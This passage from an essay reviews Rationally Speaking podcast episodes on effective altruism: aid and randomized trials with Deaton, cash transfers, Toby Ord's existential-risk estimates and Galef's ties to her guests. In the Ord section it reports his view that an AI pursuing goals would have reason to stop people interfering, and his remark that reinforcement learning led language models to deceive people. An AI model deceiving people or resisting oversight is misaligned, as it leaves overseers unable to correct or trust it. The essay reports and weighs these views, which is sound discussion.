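This answers Galef's objection but doesn't show that targeted work is better. Showing that would require comparing success rates, and counting the people who meant to save humanity but did great harm. As an example of success, Todd cites the researchers who developed oral rehydration therapy, a treatment for diarrhoea, and says that work of this kind has cut annual deaths from the disease by 3 million over five decades. Broad efforts have the advantage of helping with dangers nobody has foreseen, but speeding up science in general also brings dangerous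 inventions sooner.

Wiblin meant his advice for the next few people who might change jobs, not for everyone. As more people join a field, each adds less, and people still need to do other essential work, such as farming. 80,000 Hours accepts that if everyone followed its advice, its list "would need to be totally different". So the list isn't flawed just because society would collapse if everyone followed it. A fairer test is whether the problems at the top are still short of people.

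AI still passed that test for 80,000 Hours, which estimated that fewer than 10,000 people worldwide were working to reduce its risks. In April 2025 the organisation announced in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it would concentrate on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn to do as wide a range of tasks as people can. It would do little or no research into careers in unrelated fields. It called this a bet that might not pay off, and admitted that the shift would leave other causes more neglected. Early in 2026 it changed its wording about AGI from "by 2030" to "within the next decade", because it had come to think 2030 to 2035 more likely than any earlier date.

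Wiblin's two examples have since moved in opposite directions. In June 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* put AI-enabled power grabs near the top, replacing an older, lower entry on stable totalitarianism. It also moved nuclear weapons from a separate entry into great power conflict. In September 2026, 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* listed global health sixth of seven core problems, ahead only of climate change, though the organisation still thought it a far better choice than health or education in rich countries.

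Wiblin now also writes for a much larger audience. *Feel powerless about AI risk* (Wiblin, 2026) offers projects for the millions of people who can't change jobs. He argues that large majorities already want AI to be developed more carefully but don't yet care enough to frighten politicians. Public pressure is scarce here, and a great many people can add to it before each additional person makes little difference.

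### Deaton on aid and government

Wiblin thought that good evidence drew too many people to a problem. Angus Deaton, a Princeton economist who won the Nobel prize in 2015, thought that much of the evidence wasn't good. He appeared on 23 November 2020 in episode 246, which Rationally Speaking (2020) billed as a discussion of America's "deaths of despair" from drugs, alcohol and suicide, followed by a debate with Galef about whether effective altruism can help the poor.

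Deaton said he objected only to the effectiveness part of effective altruism. He asked Galef to imagine a man next door who treats his wife like a slave. Even if a trial had shown that women do better when given money, this woman's husband would take it. Deaton compared the husband to the governments of many poor countries, which plunder their own people. In his view, outside money becomes another source of revenue for these governments, whether donors give it to the state or to its citizens.

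The analogy rests on a theory of how countries develop. A government that depends on taxes has to offer its citizens something in return, but it can ignore them if foreigners pay its bills. Deaton wanted help *for* Africa instead of help *in* Africa, a distinction he credited to the economist Jagdish Bhagwati. Rich countries could open their markets to African goods, loosen patents on medicines and stop selling arms. Deaton had asked Singer why he never campaigned against the arms trade, and Singer had said it was too hard. Deaton's position is surprisingly close to Wiblin's, since both wanted fewer donations and more work on policy. But in a 2024 essay for the International Monetary Fund, Deaton wrote that he had become much more sceptical of free trade and felt additional obligations to his fellow citizens, which makes his proposal to open markets to African goods harder to defend.

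Galef largely accepted his account of aid in general but doubted that it applied to the narrow programmes that effective altruists favour, such as handing out bed nets. Karnofsky had made the same case in GiveWell's *The lack of controversy over well-targeted aid* (2015). He found that the three best-known critics of aid, William Easterly, Dambisa Moyo and Deaton, had each mostly objected to aid given to governments. Easterly wanted donors to get vaccines and medicines directly to the poor. Moyo had written that her book was not about charities. In his book, Deaton credited health campaigns with saving millions of lives.

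A reader asked Karnofsky whether a charity that provides health care frees a bad government from having to pay for it. Karnofsky thought this was far-fetched. The charities he recommended gave brief, light services that didn't replace clinics or clean water, mostly in poor rural places with little power to press the government for anything. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Aid effectiveness* adds MacAskill's argument that even if foreign aid had achieved nothing except the end of smallpox, it would still have saved a life for every $40,000 spent. This is a good answer to someone who thinks aid is wasted, but a weaker one to Deaton, who thinks aid also does harm, which would have to be subtracted from the benefits.

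By 2020 Deaton's position was also harsher than the one Karnofsky had found in the book, since he told Galef that aid to individuals was nearly always a mistake too. He made a partial exception for health, where he said outside campaigns had raised life expectancy "by leaps and bounds" after the Second World War. He called bed nets an intermediate case, so his view of them was not very far from Karnofsky's. He objected most to foreigners running clinics, because he thought this made a country's own health service worse. When Galef asked whether this was a conjecture, he said there was plenty of evidence from a long debate in global health.

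### Trials and Russell's chicken

They disagreed much more about randomized controlled trials. Galef said that, as she understood GiveWell's approach, most research is flawed, including most trials, but now and then there are enough good trials, in enough different places and with large enough effects, to justify acting on them. She described GiveWell's few recommendations as those exceptions. Deaton agreed that this could happen occasionally, but added that "your language drives me bananas".

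Deaton said that repeating a trial tells you nothing. He cited Bertrand Russell's chicken, which hears the farmer's footsteps and gets fed every morning, growing more confident until the day the farmer comes to wring its neck. Galef asked whether a thousand successful trials of cash transfers in many countries would also teach us nothing. Deaton said they would teach us nothing unless someone could explain why the transfers worked.

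Taken literally, that is too strong. The chicken's observations all came from one farm under one set of conditions, whereas trials in many countries at least test whether the effect holds under different conditions. But the places that agree to host trials may not be typical. The economist Hunt Allcott studied 111 trials of an American programme that sent households letters about their energy use. He found that forecasts based on the first ten were much too optimistic about the rest, because the early sites were unusually promising.

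Deaton's demand for an explanation also counts in favour of bed nets, because how they work is well understood. The mosquitoes that carry malaria mostly bite at night, and the net blocks them while its insecticide kills them. Unlike the chicken, which didn't know why the farmer fed it, researchers can therefore identify what would make the nets fail, such as mosquitoes that resist the insecticide, and watch for it.

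Deaton complained about "effect sizes" as well. To compare results across countries, researchers often divide the gain by how much the outcome varies:

$$d = \frac{\text{average with treatment} - \text{average without}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Suppose a programme raises yearly income by $100 in two districts. If the standard deviation of incomes is $200 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the effect sizes are 0.5 and 0.1, so the programme looks five times as good in the first district even though the gain is the same. Deaton said you could work out an effect size for training people and another for training dogs. He was right that the number means little without the original units, though GiveWell's estimates of deaths prevented don't depend on effect sizes.

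Galef's best moment came when Deaton said we already know what makes people better off, such as schoolteachers and malaria pills, and she asked how we know. He found the question absurd, and said nobody had ever done an experiment on aspirin. But a trial published in 1988 randomized more than 17,000 patients with suspected heart attacks and found that aspirin cut deaths from heart and blood-vessel disease by about a fifth over five weeks. The case for teachers is also less obvious than he supposed. When Indonesia doubled teachers' base pay, a trial in 360 schools found that the teachers were happier but their pupils didn't learn more.

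Deaton's argument was stronger when he asked who would run a programme after a successful trial. He discussed the "graduation" programmes, which give very poor families livestock and training and had done well in most of the countries that tested them. He accepted that they could work but doubted that ordinary civil servants, with ordinary incentives, could make them work. Researchers in Kenya tested something very similar and found that hiring extra teachers on short contracts raised test scores in schools where a nonprofit ran the scheme but had no effect where the government did. This supports Deaton's worry, although it took a randomized trial to show it. He was happy for countries to treat foreign trials as blueprints for local people to adapt, and GiveWell's method does not rule that out.

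### Cash without strings

Effective altruists have a harder time defending gifts of cash than bed nets, because a plundering government has far more use for cash. Michael Faye co-founded GiveDirectly, which gives money to very poor households with no conditions. He was the guest on episode 263, *Is cash the best way to help the poor*, on 23 December 2021. He admitted that most donors find the idea "very unappealing". Galef asked him whether the benefits last, whether recipients work less, and whether the money pushes up prices.

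His co-founder Paul Niehaus argues for cash in *Money for nothing*, an April 2026 essay. If doubling anyone's income adds the same amount of well-being, an extra dollar is worth more to a person the less they have. An average full-time American worker takes home about $170 a day, and someone at the international poverty line lives on $2.15, so the dollar does about 80 times as much good there. Prices in the poorest countries are also about a third as high, and multiplying 80 by 3.1 to account for this gives 248 times as much good. That figure assumes that the money arrives and that nobody else loses by it, which the trials have to establish.

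The largest test took place in rural Kenya. GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to over 10,500 poor households in an experiment across 653 villages, according to *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers in Kenya Podcast*, from the Oxford research centre CSAE. Dennis Egger and colleagues found that prices rose by only about 0.1% on average, and that neighbours who received nothing also spent more, because recipients bought from local businesses. Niehaus says the local economy grew by $2.50 for every dollar transferred, mainly because people earned more per hour rather than working longer hours.

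In the Philippines, however, a government programme that gave cash to most families in some villages raised the price of eggs and other fresh food there, and stunting rose among young children whose families didn't qualify. This is the kind of side effect Deaton had in mind, and a trial that measured only the recipients would have missed it.

The evidence on work is more reassuring. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues re-analysed seven trials of government cash programmes in six developing countries and found no systematic sign that recipients worked less. An early trial of GiveDirectly's own transfers found no extra spending on alcohol or tobacco.

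How long the gains last is less clear. Four years after receiving grants of about $400 to start a trade, young people in Uganda were earning 38% more than a comparison group. After nine years the comparison group's earnings had caught up, though the recipients still owned more. Getting out of poverty several years sooner is valuable, but less so than a permanent gain in income.

In 2025 the economists working in the Kenyan villages reported that 48% fewer babies died before their first birthday in households that received the money, and that hospital births rose by 45%. The gains were largest for families living near a clinic or hospital with a doctor, where they could spend the money on care. This fits Deaton's view that a country needs its own health service.

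This evidence doesn't quite settle the argument about the husband next door. The Kenyan government evidently didn't take the money, or recipients would have gained little from it, but Deaton could answer that other governments would. Comparing villages also can't detect the political harm he fears most. If aid made a national government less answerable to its people, villages with and without transfers would suffer alike. But the Kenyan transfers came to little more than $10 million, far too little to free a government from depending on its taxpayers. Deaton's theory is more plausible for countries where aid pays for much of the budget.

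GiveWell has become stricter about some programmes and more generous about others. In 2015 it was still recommending deworming, although Deaton had pointed out that a major review found little benefit. GiveWell replied that the pills were cheap enough to be worth buying even if the evidence had less than an even chance of holding up. In 2022 it dropped both deworming and GiveDirectly from its top charities, leaving four. Two years later it raised its estimate of the value of cash transfers three- to fourfold, largely because of the benefits to recipients' neighbours, but still ranked its four top charities higher. These provide bed nets, malaria medicine, vitamin A and incentives for childhood vaccination, the kind of health work to which Deaton objected least. Todd puts the cost of saving a child's life through GiveWell's best charities at about $3,000.

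## December 2021: Toby Ord on existential risk, and the show's reach

Galef interviewed Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, for episode 262 on 10 December 2021, thirteen days before Faye made the case for cash. Ord had founded Giving What We Can and recruited MacAskill to help. He had started with global poverty but had since moved on to existential risk, the subject of his 2020 book *The Precipice*.

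In the book's introduction, Ord says he was slow to turn to the future because present suffering was so great and the future so abstract. He eventually did so for much the same reasons that had drawn him to the problem of poverty. He came to think that the risks to humanity were as urgent as poverty and more neglected, and that people who don't exist yet are even less able to protect themselves than the poor are now.

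According to Rationally Speaking, Galef and Ord discussed why Ord changed his focus, which risks he considered underrated or overrated, and how to estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe. Ord had already answered these questions at length in March 2020, in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020).

### One in six

Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at about one in six, the odds of losing at Russian roulette. These are his main estimates:

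| Source of risk | Chance in the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| AI that doesn't share human values | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Human-made dangers nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural causes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total, including smaller items | 1 in 6 |

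AI makes up more than half of Ord's total risk estimate. He multiplied a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20% chance that they then lose control of their future. He does not claim that such a system would kill everyone. It might keep people alive because they were useful to it, but he would still call that an existential catastrophe, since humanity would no longer decide its own future.

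In his total of one in six, Ord assumes that people will come to recognize these dangers and act. If they mostly keep ignoring them, his estimate is one in three.

Ord thought some well-known dangers were less threatening than they sound. Astronomers believe they have found all four near-Earth asteroids more than 10 kilometres across, and none will hit the Earth in the next century. Supervolcanoes are about 100 times as likely as asteroids and comets to cause a catastrophe that threatens civilisation. Engineered pandemics worried him far more, yet the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty banning such weapons, had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's.

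Ord had hoped to show that climate change could hardly be an existential risk. He found a good study that ruled out a runaway greenhouse effect, in which the oceans evaporate and the Earth becomes like Venus. But scientists were less sure about a milder version that could still warm the Earth by 40°C. Ord doubted that it would happen, but couldn't dismiss it as firmly as he had wanted to.

### Two thousand centuries of survival

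Ord's low figure for natural causes rests partly on the record of survival that Wiblin had pointed to, which for *Homo sapiens* is about 2,000 centuries long. If the risk of extinction in each century is *r*, the chance of surviving *n* centuries is

$$(1-r)^n$$

If the natural extinction risk were 1% per century, our species would have had about a two in a billion chance of lasting 2,000 centuries, so the risk is almost certainly lower than that. The chance would be 37% with a risk of 1 in 2,000 per century and 82% with 1 in 10,000, so we can't tell from survival alone which of those two is closer. The genus *Homo* is more than ten times as old as our species, which favours the lower figure. This reasoning covers undiscovered natural dangers too, as long as they haven't been growing.

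One objection is that only survivors can make this calculation. If people lived on a thousand planets and died out on most of them, the survivors would still look back on a long history and conclude that they were safe. Ord replied that if the risk were high, nearly everyone who asked the question would be asking it early in their species' history, not 2,000 centuries in. Koehler pointed out that a species might need most of that time to become clever enough to ask. Ord accepted that this complicates the argument, and said that some theories about reasoning from one's own existence could pose problems for parts of the book.

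The same argument doesn't work for new technologies. Countries had had nuclear weapons for 76 years when Ord came on the podcast. Even if those weapons had a 50% chance per century of destroying humanity, the chance of surviving those 76 years would have been about 59%, so humanity's survival is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Ord was careful to say that this doesn't show the risk is high. Pandemics fall somewhere in between, because people now travel more and live closer together, but also understand germs and have antibiotics.

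Engineered diseases differ from natural ones because someone may be designing them to kill. Natural viruses evolve to spread, and killing the host is an advantage only if it helps them spread. Ord also thought past attacks could become a poor guide to future risk, because very few people have ever been able to make a catastrophic weapon. If a thousand times as many could, one of them might want to.

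### Putting a number on something that has never happened

Ord separates the figures that scientists can defend from his own guesses, which he doesn't expect readers to find compelling. He gives the guesses anyway because words like "serious" are too vague. "Serious" could describe a one in a million risk, which is enough to make people wear a seat belt, or a one in ten risk.

In 2011 Karnofsky had advised donors to pull surprising estimates back towards what they would have believed beforehand. A sceptic could do that here by starting with a tiny probability of extinction and demanding strong evidence before raising it. Ord thought this attitude may help scientists avoid false discoveries, but he believed people deciding what to do should start from a realistic estimate. He said the typical AI researcher saw about a 50% chance of AI overtaking humans within the century, and he put the chance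 of people then losing control between 5% and 95%. Multiplying the two gives a risk between 2.5% and 47.5%, so his 10% is an average over a wide range, and modest new evidence could change it a lot.

Koehler worried that this reasoning implied people should be most concerned about whatever they knew least about. Ord agreed that uncertainty isn't enough by itself. He would be much less concerned about AI without the further arguments that humans control the planet because of their intelligence and that a system pursuing almost any goal would have reason to stop people from interfering.

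The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates like these are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can work out the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can work out the chance of an asteroid strike from orbits. Estimates of extinction caused by AI rest on judgment alone, because there are no past cases and no tested theory. A good forecasting record doesn't help much, since someone can be accurate about elections and still be wrong by a factor of a hundred about very rare events.

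A tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022 gives this criticism some support. Experts on the various risks put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, while superforecasters, people with excellent records on ordinary questions, put it at 1%. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. Both figures are well below Ord's, though he was also counting disasters that people survive. The superforecasters do seem to have underestimated how quickly AI would improve. They gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and two systems did so in July 2025. This doesn't mean they were wrong about extinction.

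Carl Shulman's answer to such doubts is that the estimates don't have to be very accurate. Shulman worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the Ord episode page links to his interview with 80,000 Hours on the "common-sense case" for reducing existential risk. He ignores future generations altogether. If the US government will pay $4 million to save one American, saving all of them is worth about $1,300 trillion. With Ord's one in six, reducing the risk by a hundredth of its size is worth

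$$\$1{,}300 \text{ trillion} \times \tfrac{1}{6} \times \tfrac{1}{100} \approx \$2.2 \text{ trillion}$$

Using the superforecasters' estimate of 1%, the same proportional reduction is still worth $130 billion. A government could therefore think Ord is far too pessimistic and still have good reason to spend more on prevention.

Using Ord's figure makes the calculation overstate the case somewhat, because it treats every existential catastrophe as the death of every American, while people survive in some of Ord's AI catastrophes. The calculation also leaves out how much the spending would achieve. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley propose a programme costing under $400 billion over ten years, including better protective equipment, safer laboratories and research on AI safety. They expect it to cut the chance of a catastrophe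 that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

If Americans are as likely to die in such a catastrophe as anyone else, the programme would save about 180,000 of them on average, at roughly $2.2 million each. That is well below the $10 million or more at which US agencies routinely value a life, according to the economist Charles Jones in *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk*. But if the programme were only a tenth as effective as Shulman and Thornley expect, each life would cost $22 million and the programme would fail the cost-benefit test. They support their estimate of a 0.1-point reduction in risk mainly by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and judge whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. Their case therefore tolerates large errors in the estimated size of the risk better than errors in the programme's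 estimated effect.

Shulman and Thornley also think a government that took the longtermist argument literally would impose extreme sacrifices on people alive today for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would never accept this. They argue that policies based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would require much smaller sacrifices and reduce existential risk almost as much.

### What Ord has changed since

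Ord reviewed his estimates in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he gave in February 2024. He didn't offer new numbers, because he had mostly rounded the old ones to the nearest factor of ten and none had changed by that much. But he thought the risk from climate change had gone down and the risk from nuclear war had gone up.

Emissions were no longer heading for the worst of the standard scenarios. Scientists had also narrowed their estimate of how much the Earth warms when carbon dioxide doubles, from a likely range of 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. The narrower range made both mild and extreme warming less likely, and most of the existential risk came from extreme warming. Ord pointed out that people had caused the first change by cutting emissions, while the second was a discovery about how the climate had been all along.

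On nuclear war, Ord cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the loss of a foundation that had supplied about 45% of the field's funding. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in February 2026, and the two countries couldn't renew it. His original estimate was only 1 in 1,000 partly because scientists knew of no way for a war with existing arsenals to wipe out humanity, but he now expected the arsenals to grow.

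Covid made Ord more optimistic about pandemic risk in some ways and more pessimistic in others. Scientists developed several vaccines within a year, much faster than experts had expected. But governments spent little on preparing for the next pandemic, and researchers continued to make some viruses more dangerous in order to study them.

He thought the news about AI was mixed too. *The Precipice* had concentrated on systems that pursue goals, like the game-playing programs of the time. Language models weren't inherently like that, and they had been trained on so much human writing that the difficulty was now making them care about what people value rather than teaching them what it is. Ord welcomed governments' new interest in AI but feared the race between large technology companies. By November 2025 he was less reassured about language models. According to Metacast's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*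 (2025), he said that further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for getting results, had led them to pursue goals and even to deceive people.

### The audience

The newest episode listed in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Rationally Speaking Podcast* is still Faye's, which is about poverty rather than extinction, so the series ended with it after 263 episodes.

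Galef told Wiblin in 2017 that a typical episode reached about 35,000 listeners, and an occasional one about 100,000. GiveWell had been advertising on the show for a few months, and had told her that her podcast brought in a disproportionate share of its donations compared with the other places it advertised. This is the best evidence that the show led people to donate. When Wiblin suggested that she had taught her audience well, Galef replied that she might have chosen them well instead, and that it was hard to tell the difference. She was right to be cautious, since people who enjoy an hour on research methods may be inclined to give to GiveWell without being taught anything.

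Some of these listeners were certainly skeptics. Galef recorded an episode every year at the Northeast Conference on Science and Skepticism, which she called her roots, and one 2017 episode carried adverts for both GiveWell and the conference. She told Wiblin that skeptics cared about evidence as much as effective altruists did, but were less interested in asking which problem matters most and concentrated on defending scientific consensus against pseudoscience and fraud.

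The show also introduced listeners to the movement's concerns through guests who weren't there to promote it. In June 2015 the economist David Roodman, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, explained why microfinance wouldn't end poverty. Two weeks later the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch argued for halting research that makes viruses more dangerous. Ord was still criticizing such research in 2024.

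Effective altruists also listened to the show. 80,000 Hours re-released the Wiblin interview on its podcast, and excerpts from the Deaton debate appeared on the EA Forum, where members of the movement discuss its ideas. This shows that they valued the conversations, but not that the show persuaded any skeptics to become effective altruists.

### How close was Galef to her guests?

Galef had closer ties to the movement than most interviewers have to the people they interview. In 2017 she was a part-time contractor for Karnofsky's Open Philanthropy. She hosted dinners at which experts who disagreed about important questions tried to work out why, in front of influential people from technology, finance, government and the media. She thought Karnofsky's main aim was to get such people to engage seriously with the questions effective altruism asks, or similar ones. Penguin Random House's author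 page, *Julia Galef*, also describes her as an adviser to OpenAI, one of the companies building the technology Ord fears most. Several guests were also close to one another. Ord, for example, had been a trustee of 80,000 Hours, the organisation of Todd, MacAskill and Wiblin, since it began.

She still criticised the movement in front of an 80,000 Hours audience, telling Wiblin that some effective altruists trusted explicit frameworks such as utilitarianism too much. When a conclusion feels wrong, she argued, people should try to find out why before acting on it, because the feeling may reveal a fault in the framework. She had seen a few people break promises on utilitarian grounds, and rather more defend this as a general rule, though she suspected that the community was more honest than the world at large. These concerns looked more serious after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed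 in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. People still disagree about how far his moral views led him to commit it.

She also wondered whether the movement was growing too fast. A political campaign needs as many votes and donations as it can get, but a scientific community has to be more selective to keep its standards of discussion high. She placed effective altruism between the two and wasn't sure how fast it should grow.

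Little suggests that these ties made her go easy on particular guests. She raised the standard objections with Faye and questioned Wiblin's case for targeting particular catastrophes. She also invited critics, including Deaton and, in November 2018, the political scientist Rob Reich. Rationally Speaking billed Reich's episode as a debate about his criticisms of philanthropy, including whether donations should be tax-deductible. She defended GiveWell's approach against Deaton after GiveWell had paid to advertise on her show, but she had been making similar arguments about evidence for years, and Deaton had every chance to answer.

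Galef's interviewing style probably softened the conversations more than her ties did. She had found that people learn more about a disagreement by trying to understand each other's reasoning than by trying to change each other's minds, and on the podcast she mostly asked guests how they knew their claims were true. This works well for a claim about bed nets but less well for exposing an assumption that host and guest share, and Galef told Wiblin that she was perhaps "more of a preference utilitarian" than a hedonistic one. She and MacAskill spent little time on the view that people should simply do what is right, which a host less comfortable with weighing outcomes might have pressed harder. But Pigliucci was such a host, and listeners complained that he hadn't challenged Singer enough.
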